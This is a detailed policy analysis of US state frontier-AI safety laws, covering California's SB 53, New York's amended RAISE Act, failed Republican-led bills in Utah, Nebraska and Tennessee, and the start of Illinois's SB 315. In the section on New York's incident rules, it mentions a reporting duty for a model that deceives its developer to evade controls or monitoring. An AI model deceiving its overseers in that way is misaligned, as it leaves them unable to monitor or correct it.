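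It's also unclear which employees count as having a safety role. LawAI thinks that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide. If a company retaliates, the state's Labor Commissioner can fine it just $10,000, although the employee can also sue.

San Francisco Public Press was wrong to report that whistleblowers have no protection before harm occurs. An employee in a safety role is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. An older California law also gives every employee some protection for reporting illegal activity. That now includes violations of SB 53, so a junior engineer who finds out that the company has lied about its safety framework can safely tell the attorney general. The newspaper also listed the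 right to hide trade secrets among the ways the final version was weaker, but the July version had already included it.

The newspaper's reporting on the amendments is still the most thorough available. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism helped pay for the newspaper's investigation of the whistleblower rules. Tallinn's fund supports the Tarbell Center as well as Encode and the Secure AI Project, so one of the sponsors' donors may have helped pay for some of the harshest criticism of their bill.

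The criticism of the law's incident-reporting rules is stronger. Under the final law, a company whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then it may be too late for the state to prevent an attack. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they are its most valuable part. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards, a danger that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained to San Francisco Public Press.

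Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 53 and helps fund Encode, called the theft of model weights a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Of all the cuts, this one seems the hardest to justify, since a confidential report to the state would have been little burden for a company.

### Could the sponsors have got more?

The sponsors probably didn't need to make all these concessions to get SB 53 through the Legislature. SB 1047 was far stricter, yet it passed both houses by large majorities, and its final version drew just one more no vote in the Senate than SB 53 did. The membership of both houses changed a little between the two bills, but a tougher SB 53 would very likely have passed.

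Winning Newsom's approval was harder. His office took part in the discussions this time, so Wiener and the sponsors could find out what he would accept while they could still change the bill, which they hadn't managed in 2024. But Newsom's office hasn't revealed which provisions would have led to another veto. He may have insisted on removing the audits, or he might have accepted them with a start date more than four years away.

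Woodside defended the law as "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody knows yet which harms AI will cause, so the law should first make companies disclose what they know, which would help legislators write better rules later. That is a good reason to begin with transparency rather than technical standards, but a poor one for dropping the audits and the reports of stolen weights, which would also have generated evidence.

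Still, the sponsors were right to accept the final version if the alternative was another veto. Without SB 53, companies would have had no legal duty in California to publish a safety framework or follow it, and employees who reported a catastrophic risk would have had less protection. The sponsors could also seek stronger requirements in a later session, although Wiener said in November 2025, while running for Congress, that he had no plans to update the law.

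## Who campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, and how much of it survived?

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes did most of the visible work on the RAISE Act. They got it through both houses in June 2025, but in December Governor Kathy Hochul made them accept a rewrite based on California's SB 53. The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether, an advocacy group for families, made the best-known public appeal for the bill. Encode also supported the bill, but much less visibly than it had supported SB 53.

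### Bores's first draft

Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and worked at the data company Palantir and then at startups before entering politics. He gave the leading AI companies an early draft in autumn 2024, around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a second draft that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some groups responded in detail, but Bores complained that others, particularly California venture capital groups, suggested no edits and then spent money trying to kill the bill.

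He said he wrote it because AI companies weren't keeping the voluntary promises they had made to the White House in 2023. Some were releasing models without publishing any safety information.

MIT Technology Review saw an unpublished draft of the bill and described it in an article that Government Technology reprinted as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. The draft was a trimmed version of SB 1047. Bores kept the safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. He left out the new state board, the public computing cluster, and the shutdown requirement that had caused much argument about open models.

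Neither article mentions an outside group helping to write the bill. This is weak evidence that none did, since outside drafting in Albany leaves little trace. But Bores also needed less help than Senator Scott Wiener because of his technical background.

### What the Legislature removed

Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual audit by an independent third party. It protected employees who reported serious dangers, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those dangers.

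Both provisions were dropped before the Legislature passed the bill on 12 June, so Hochul didn't remove them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) wrongly lists an annual audit among the law's requirements, but it was only in the earlier draft.

The Legislature also replaced the bill's percentage-based maximum fines with fixed amounts. In the March version, the maximum was 5% of a company's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations. The new maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Both versions give the same maximums for a company that has spent $200 million, but the fixed amounts are lower for companies that have spent more, so the change helped the largest developers most. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced a first fine of up to $50 million under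 the March version, instead of $10 million.

The bill had support from both parties. The New York State Senate website lists the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo among Gounardes's co-sponsors, along with Julia Salazar, a democratic socialist.

### What the safety groups did

Encode says it helped pass the RAISE Act, but there is little public evidence of how. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, names Encode's Adam Billen as one of the bill's proponents in June 2025. The main press accounts of the later negotiations don't mention Encode or the Secure AI Project. Either group may have lobbied privately, but neither was prominent in the public campaign.

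In California, SB 1047's sponsors sat in on many of the negotiations, but Bores described New York's final talks as being between himself, Gounardes and Hochul.

Some people worried about AI catastrophe acted on their own. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, explained how New Yorkers could contact Hochul and ask her not to reduce the bill to "parity with SB 53". By then, supporters knew that this was the likely compromise.

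The Tech Oversight Project was more visible. According to its own account, published the day after Hochul signed the bill, it signed a coalition letter on 17 November supporting the bill and organised a parents' letter with ParentsTogether in December (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

### Letters and a poll

San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that legislators received 79 letters about the bill, of which 73 supported it. The supporters included AI safety groups, startups, independent experts and even some venture capital firms. The count measures how well each side organised its letter-writers rather than what New Yorkers thought. It also leaves out advertising and lobbying of the governor, where the opponents put much of their effort.

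Supporters cited a poll that found 84% of New Yorkers in favour of the RAISE Act and 8% against. Shelter (2025) described the results in *NEW POLL*. His firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025. The article is marked "sponsored content" but doesn't name the sponsor or say who paid for the poll.

It doesn't print the question either. Shelter describes the RAISE Act as requiring companies to test the most advanced AI for dangers such as "disruptions to our power grid" and to add reasonable safeguards if they find serious threats, or answer to the attorney general. If respondents read something similar, the poll was as one-sided as the Action Fund's poll on SB 1047.

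The breakdown by race also looks odd. Shelter reports support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. White voters are the majority in New York, so total support should be higher than 84% unless the remaining voters were far less enthusiastic. Most New Yorkers probably did like the idea of the bill, but 84% is likely an overestimate.

### The parents' letter

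On 12 December, more than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul, urging her to sign the bill as the Legislature had passed it. Some had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots and social media. In the letter, published by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), the parents argued that governments had waited too long to regulate social media and that the delay had harmed children. The Verge covered the letter the same day.

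Parents are persuasive advocates because nobody can plausibly accuse them of protecting a business or dismiss their fears as science fiction. A governor who talks about protecting children also can't easily ignore them. The Tech Oversight Project promoted a second public appeal that week, an opinion piece in the Buffalo News by two students who asked why they had to follow rules when AI companies didn't (The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025)).

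However, the letter misdescribed the bill. It gave a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" as an example of a failure that would stop a company from releasing its system. The bill banned release only if a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human involvement. A chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide would have fallen far below that threshold, so the bill would have done very little about self-harm, even though some parents may have signed the letter for that reason.

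The letter also praised the bill for not creating "a new bureaucracy", but a week later the bill's sponsors celebrated a new state office as one of their main achievements.

The letter didn't achieve its aim, since Hochul signed the bill only after legislators had agreed to major changes. She had sent them her rewrite three days before the letter. The letter may have helped Bores and Gounardes restore some of what she had removed, but nobody involved has said so.

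### Text messages, form letters and advertisements

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, launched its campaign in June 2025 with a memo opposing the RAISE Act and other AI bills (City & State, *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, 2025). After the vote, it focused on the governor.

The network's Facebook advertisements gave people a form letter to send to Hochul's office. In one contract with the network, which Transformer found in state records, a lobbying firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", meaning it would recruit people to post on social media, sign petitions and talk to their communities. The RAISE Act's supporters also had a form letter, which cited the 84% poll.

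The American Innovators Network also sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks before Hochul's decision. On its campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, it asked visitors to tell Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Anyone who left a phone number agreed to receive automated calls and texts. Gounardes joked to San Francisco Public Press that the messages claimed the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

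Another American Innovators Network page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down". This was misleading because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and few startups have ever had that much money.

In a better version of the argument, Jack Clark of Anthropic said the bill was a risk to smaller companies and that some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. A company can spend $100 million of its investors' money on training before it earns anything, and a $10 million fine would hurt that company far more than it would hurt Google.

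The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wrote to legislators in June that the bill was "unworkable". On 23 November it began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", which cost at most about $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Field (2025) pointed out in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the Alliance's members also include New York University, Cornell and other universities. Field asked the universities whether they knew they were part of a campaign against the bill, and none answered.

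Bores said that Andreessen Horowitz was phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to criticise the bill, a tactic that had worked well against SB 1047. By the autumn Bores was running for Congress himself, and a super PAC backed by the AI industry began attacking him over the RAISE Act.

### Raising money for the governor

Both sides raised money for Hochul, who was running for re-election in 2026, while she was deciding what to do with the bill. On 3 October Bores co-hosted an event at a Manhattan restaurant that raised nearly $250,000 for her, San Francisco Public Press wrote, citing the New York Times. The guests included AI experts and software engineers. The investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, a trade association that had lobbied against the bill, also helped raise money for her. Conway was among those suspected of influencing Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

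David Dayen of The American Prospect reported that some of his sources thought Hochul had held the bill for so long to get as much as possible from both sides. This is only suspicion, and New York governors routinely leave controversial bills until December. It's also awkward for the bill's supporters to complain that money bought access to Hochul when the bill's own author had raised so much money.

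The donations don't explain the outcome very well. To tell whether Hochul simply rewarded the side that gave more, we would need to know how much Conway and Tech:NYC raised, and neither Dayen nor San Francisco Public Press gives a figure.

### How Hochul used the six months

A New York governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after receiving it. The Legislature usually waits to send a bill until the governor asks for it, and Hochul waited from June until December.

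This delay helped the bill's opponents more than any advertisement did. In June no state had a frontier AI law, so Hochul could sign the bill, veto it or negotiate a new text from scratch. After Newsom, a fellow Democrat, signed SB 53 on 29 September, she had a complete alternative that companies were preparing to follow. Tech companies that had wanted a veto could now ask New York to match California, which sounded much more reasonable.

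On 9 December Hochul sent legislators a "redline", a copy of the bill with her edits. She had replaced the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Sending the redline started the ten-day period, so Bores and Gounardes had until 19 December to reach a deal or risk a veto.

At first neither side would move, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislators then won several changes to her version:

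- companies would report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report when they reasonably believed one had happened;
- safety frameworks would describe "in detail" how a company handles risks, rather than how it approaches them;
- fines for repeat violations would rise from $1 million to $3 million;
- a new state office would oversee the law.

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In her signing memo, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was reasonable, because the bill didn't define words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable", so companies would have had to guess what the attorney general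 would accept. But she removed the ban on taking unreasonable risks when she could have asked legislators to define the term.

Bores and Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026. The second house passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the stricter original seems to have been in force for eight days, too briefly to matter.

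### What changed

The table compares the bill the Legislature passed with the amended law and SB 53. The New York State Senate published the texts used for both New York versions.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with most of the duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
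| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Size of a catastrophe | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or over $1 billion | More than 50, or over $1 billion |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
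| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protections | None | None | Employees in safety roles |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

The change from training costs to revenue lets some important companies avoid most of the law. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models but has no product to sell. The June version might also have covered some Chinese developers that earn too little to count as large under the new one. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are.

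The loss of the ban on releasing dangerous models matters more. The June version barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. The amended law's section on violations provides only for fines. A company now has to publish a framework and follow it, so the attorney general can act against a dangerous release only if the company violates its framework or the law's reporting or honesty requirements.

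### Which incidents companies must report

Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to far fewer incidents. The June version covered stolen or leaked model weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, unauthorised use, and the failure of important safeguards. Companies had to report any of these incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. In the amended law, theft of the weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury.

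Under the amended law, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many AI safety researchers would consider such a report one of the most important warnings a company could give. San Francisco Public Press therefore went a little too far when it concluded that companies now have to report almost nothing until after a disaster.

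Gounardes can't have written the original rule on stolen weights to avoid California's mistake, as the newspaper also suggests he did, because the rule was already in his bill in March 2025 and Wiener didn't weaken California's until September. Hochul later replaced New York's rule with California's weaker one.

Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the amended law doesn't provide any fine for those that don't.

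### The new office

The amended law creates a regulator, which the bill passed in June did not. The regulator is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that oversees banks and insurers, and large developers must pay its costs. They must also file a statement every two years to operate in New York. Privately held companies must list every owner of 5% or more, which could show the state who profits from companies that usually keep this secret. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

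The office can write rules to implement the law and may add new reporting requirements. It will publish a report every year from 2028, with recommendations for changing the law.

New York's office can ask companies for more information without waiting for the Legislature, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53. This power is the best argument that Bores and Gounardes got something valuable from the negotiations. But the office can't restore the ban on dangerous releases, and a governor who wanted a lighter law may not appoint people who are eager to use its powers.

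The amendment also delayed the RAISE Act's effective date to 1 January 2027, so companies had no duties under it for the first year after Hochul signed it in December 2025.

### A copy of California's law, or a common floor?

According to the San Francisco Public Press, the rewrite makes New York's and California's laws "nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect". The newspaper found that the provisions New York took from California are about 95% identical to the original text. Gounardes told the newspaper that the governor had demanded this and that legislators could not talk her office out of it.

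The industry's reaction supports this reading. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. In the American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the group's director appreciated the amendments but still complained about a growing patchwork. This suggests that copying another state's law won't satisfy opponents who don't want any state laws.

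Hochul described the similarity as an advantage. She said the law created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government did nothing, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. Bores went further, saying in a City & State article republished by Route Fifty that the negotiations had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The two legislators' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists the new office, the faster reporting and the higher repeat fines as improvements on California's law. It doesn't mention that the Legislature had passed a ban on dangerous releases and fines ten times as high as those in the signed law.

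The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) falls between these two, describing the law as closely tracking California's but differing in a few important ways. That seems right about the text. The amended RAISE Act adds fairly little as a safety measure, because the largest developers already have to follow nearly all the same rules in California. It mattered more as a precedent, because it showed that a second state could adopt SB 53 and make it slightly stricter. Illinois later chose the same deadline and fines as New York.

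Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press in January 2026 that he was happy with where the negotiations had ended but would try to fix the reporting rules in future. In May he introduced a bill to address a different weakness by requiring the new office to set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. The standards would be meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill would restore part of what Hochul had removed, but through a regulator instead of a direct ban. LegiList records no action since the bill went to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it.

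## What did the groups try in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee?

In the winter of 2025–26, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in three Republican-led states. In each, they backed a Republican's bill that combined frontier safety rules with protections for children who use chatbots. All three bills failed after the White House intervened.

### Why the bills combined chatbots with catastrophic risk

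The fullest example is Nebraska's LB 1083, which Senators Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn introduced on 15 January 2026. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) covered "large chatbot providers" and large frontier developers, the latter with nearly the same thresholds as California's SB 53. A large chatbot provider was a company with annual revenue of at least $25 million and a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly active users. Both kinds of company would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report incidents to the attorney general. For a chatbot provider, an incident meant the chatbot treating a minor in a way that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a person did it.

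The combination had a legal purpose. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws suggested that child safety laws might be exempt. Storer told a hearing in February that the bill complied with the order for this reason, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, later made the same argument for the Tennessee bill.

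It also brought in allies who would have had little reason to testify about bioweapons. The Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction spoke in favor of LB 1083, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) lists no opponents.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia linked the harm chatbots can do to whether companies follow their safety plans. He told the House about a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), Fiefia said the company had released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols". If that is right, the death is a good argument for making companies follow their safety plans, but in a bill covering both subjects, only the chatbot half would cover a single death.

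Illinois also had such a bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026). The design is weak because legislators can keep the half about children and drop the other, as happened in Nebraska and, by its author's account, in Tennessee.

### Utah

Fiefia has a background in technology and was running for the state senate in April 2026 on a pledge to tackle AI, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). He introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in January. The bill required large AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, and it protected employees who reported safety concerns. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

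The Washington Examiner found in public records that Encode and the Secure AI Project had registered lobbyists in Utah in the months before. Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced the bill. The gift probably didn't persuade Fiefia of anything, since he seems to have been interested in AI already. It was still a poor decision by Encode, because it gave opponents an easy way to suggest that an outside group had bought the bill.

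Encode then paid for a poll, which found broad support for the bill, and cited the results in mass texts urging voters to contact their representatives. The American Innovators Network had used texts against New York's RAISE Act a few months earlier.

*Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the bill's announcement in Utah Policy, reported 90% support among Utah voters. Real support was probably lower, since a California poll on SB 1047 found 62% support when an opponent of that bill helped write the questions.

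A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously, News From The States reported. The White House was already trying to stop the bill, and officials urged Fiefia in several conversations over two weeks not to go ahead, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that the officials hadn't offered any changes that would make the bill acceptable.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The full text is one sentence, in which the office declares itself "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" without giving a legal reason.

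The most likely reason is that HB 286 resembles California's SB 53. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had criticised the California law for adding to a patchwork of state rules. He could describe that law as a product of a Democratic state, but not if Utah passed a similar law.

Fiefia answered by thanking the White House for its engagement. He said they "did not fully align on the path forward" and hoped they could still find common ground. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) reported that other supporters put up digital billboards aimed at Sacks in downtown Salt Lake City. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise to leave child-safety laws alone.

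Despite all this, the bill never got a final vote. During the floor debate, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means setting a bill aside. Other bills on chatbots and deepfakes continued through the legislature, so Utah's leaders were still interested in regulating AI.

### Nebraska

In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project both had registered lobbyists by 11 January, four days before Storer and Bosn introduced LB 1083. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Journal* (2026) lists both groups as clients of the same Lincoln firm, Radcliffe Gilbertson & Brady. It also lists Benjamin Snyder of Encode, who registered in his own name.

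The two groups were clearly working together, as they had in California. The Washington Examiner reported that they hired the firm within days of each other, and treated this as a sign of close coordination. But the firm had more than 40 clients, including Apple, Tyson Foods and the state's liquor wholesalers, so sharing it is weak evidence on its own.

The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, not counting staff time, according to the newspaper, which called this a considerable sum for a state campaign. The total comes to roughly $10,000 a month for each group.

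Nobody could have written a bill as long and technical as LB 1083 in the four days after 11 January, so the work must have started earlier. The text suggests that the groups, or someone who knew their bills well, had helped. It would have restored three provisions that SB 53 lost in September 2025:

- companies would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt;
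- the attorney general could update the definitions of the companies covered every year;
- whistleblower protections would cover all of a company's employees, not only those in safety roles.

The bill's chatbot thresholds, $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, also match those in the Tennessee bill, as described in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). The two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen the same figures independently.

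At the hearing on 9 February, Doris argued that most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI. He wanted companies to write and publish their own safety standards, "so we can hold them to their own promises". Bebe Strnad of the state attorney general's office, which would have had to enforce the law, agreed. She said the bill left technical decisions to developers but gave the state a way to hold them accountable.

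Storer made LB 1083 her priority bill ten days later. The committee then voted 7–0 to advance it, but with an amendment that replaced the entire text with another senator's chatbot bill. The new text had no frontier rules, but its chatbot rules were much tougher than those in Storer's version. It would have barred minors from chatbots with human-like features, required companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit, and let parents sue for up to $10,000 per incident.

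A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in April, reported that White House officials had spoken to Nebraska legislators to push for changes. Storer didn't respond to Axios, and nobody has said publicly that the White House asked for this amendment. It would be strange for an administration opposed to heavy regulation to request all of it. The committee may have dropped the frontier rules under pressure and then chosen the replacement itself.

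The legislature indefinitely postponed LB 1083 on 17 April, as LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records. By then Nebraska had a different chatbot law, LB 525. According to FastDemocracy (2026), it combined rules on farm data with a chatbot bill by Senator Eliot Bostar, and all 49 senators, including Storer, had voted for it. Tech Nebraska, an industry association, had supported Bostar's bill, partly because it didn't let individuals sue.

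### Tennessee

In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 and its House version, HB 1898, were called the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. They required safety plans from frontier developers, child-safety plans from chatbot providers, and incident reports from both. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists before legislators introduced the bill and again appeared to share a firm.

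The newspaper also found that the two groups run an organisation called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for the bill. This is the most questionable of their tactics because the name suggests a local movement, while the newspaper describes the groups behind it as based in Washington and San Francisco. Tennesseans may well have joined the organisation, but voters would want to know who was running the campaign when deciding how much weight to give the poll.

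Tennessee's bill, unlike Nebraska's, had organised opponents. NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies, called its requirements "sweeping, vague and unworkable", raised constitutional objections, and warned that it would put the state in conflict with federal policy. The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, which campaigns against government spending, wrote to House members opposing the fines (CCAGW (2026)).

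Yager was still promoting both halves of the bill on 24 March, when he told one committee that it was "dear to my heart" because it protected children, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Two weeks later he asked another committee to remove the frontier rules. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said, adding that a phone call that morning had led to the deletions. He assured the committee that the bill no longer regulated companies just for being frontier developers and now covered "only chatbots."

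The Secure AI Project went along with this. On 14 April Doris told the state's AI advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text included its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He presented the review as a reason to pass the bill. StateScoop describes the amended bill as still covering frontier developers, which contradicts Yager. Senators filed further amendments after Yager spoke, so the text may have changed again.

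Despite the concession, the Senate sent the bill back to committee on 15 April, and it died there when the session ended. The House passed its own version 94 to 0 the next day, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows. It had adopted three amendments first, so the vote isn't clear evidence that members supported the original frontier rules. Tennessee's legislature did pass a separate chatbot bill, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

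A White House official told Axios that the administration was eager to work with partners on a national framework, and a source said the bills had come up in broader conversations about the president's priorities. Some of the legislators objected. One Republican, whom Axios didn't name, complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

The administration was making similar calls elsewhere. In *SCOOP*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) reported that the sponsor of an AI liability bill in Missouri said the White House had discussed softening it. According to MultiState, Missouri risked losing $900 million in federal broadband money over the bill. There is no public evidence of such an explicit threat in Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee, but legislators there would have known that the federal government could withhold funds.

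### Outside pressure or local demand?

The Washington Examiner argues that two groups with liberal donors and staff created a rift between the Trump administration and Republican states. Its earlier article, *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, accused them of "quietly stoking the flames" in Utah. The newspaper also quoted a 2021 warning from Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center that conservative groups deserve scepticism if they move left as liberal money arrives. Watson was writing about conservative organisations in general.

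The groups didn't dispute the newspaper's facts in their replies. The Secure AI Project said that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails in every state where it works, and that this probably explains much of the "inbound interest" it gets from elected officials. It didn't name any legislator who had approached it first. In Nebraska, at least, the groups had lobbyists before the bill existed, though Storer could have contacted them before that.

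In three 2025 surveys of American voters, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding state AI laws. Opposing an override isn't the same as supporting a particular bill, but the institute can't plausibly be called a front for the Left. The Washington Examiner itself ran *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion piece defending HB 286.

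The groups probably supplied much of the frontier language, and the legislators supplied the concern about children. Yager and Storer talked mainly about children when they defended their bills. This would explain why the frontier rules were so easy to remove. Yager could give them up after one phone call and still tell his constituents that he was protecting their children. Those rules were a large part of why the Secure AI Project was in Tennessee.

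The complaint about outsiders also applies to the other side. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had registered lobbyists in Nebraska that January, though the register doesn't show which bills they worked on. The most effective outsider in all three states was the White House, which stopped or helped to weaken bills that had passed every recorded committee vote without opposition.

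## How did Illinois come to require outside audits?

The Illinois Legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, sixteen days after its text first appeared. The act requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement that legislators had removed from both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, Governor JB Pritzker was eager to sign it, and most of its text came from the California and New York laws.

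### Two earlier attempts

Daniel Didech, a Democrat in the Illinois House, proposed requiring audits in February 2025, when no state had a frontier AI law. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) would have applied to any company that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a single model. A House committee approved it 7 to 4. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed it, arguing that companies would find it hard to comply and might have to reveal trade secrets, and the full House never voted on it.

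A year later Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, introduced a bill much closer to California's. It included ILCompute, a public computing cluster like CalCompute, but its official summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), doesn't mention audits. The Senate never voted on that bill. Edly-Allen started again in May with SB 315, which included outside audits but not ILCompute.

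Nobody has said publicly who made that change. Didech is an obvious candidate, since he had already proposed audits and became SB 315's House sponsor. The Secure AI Project is another, since it publicly argued for the audits.

### The bill OpenAI preferred

The day after Edly-Allen introduced her first bill, Senator Bill Cunningham, another Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would have applied even if a model helped someone kill 100 people with a biological weapon. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

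The Secure AI Project opposed it too. Scott Wisor said the group had polled people in Illinois and found 90% against exempting AI companies from liability, according to a WIRED story quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question, as Wisor described it, left out what companies would have to do to qualify for the exemption, so the true figure is probably lower.

OpenAI then changed course. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, said the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That is hard to believe, because the shield was the main point of the bill. But the embarrassment over SB 3444 may have helped SB 315 by making OpenAI keener to endorse a real safety bill. Cunningham also became a co-sponsor of SB 315.

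### Sixteen days in May

Illinois legislators often keep nearly empty bills in reserve to fill in late in the session. One of these, SB 315, had been pending since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech". According to LegiScan, Edly-Allen filed a full text on 11 May 2026.

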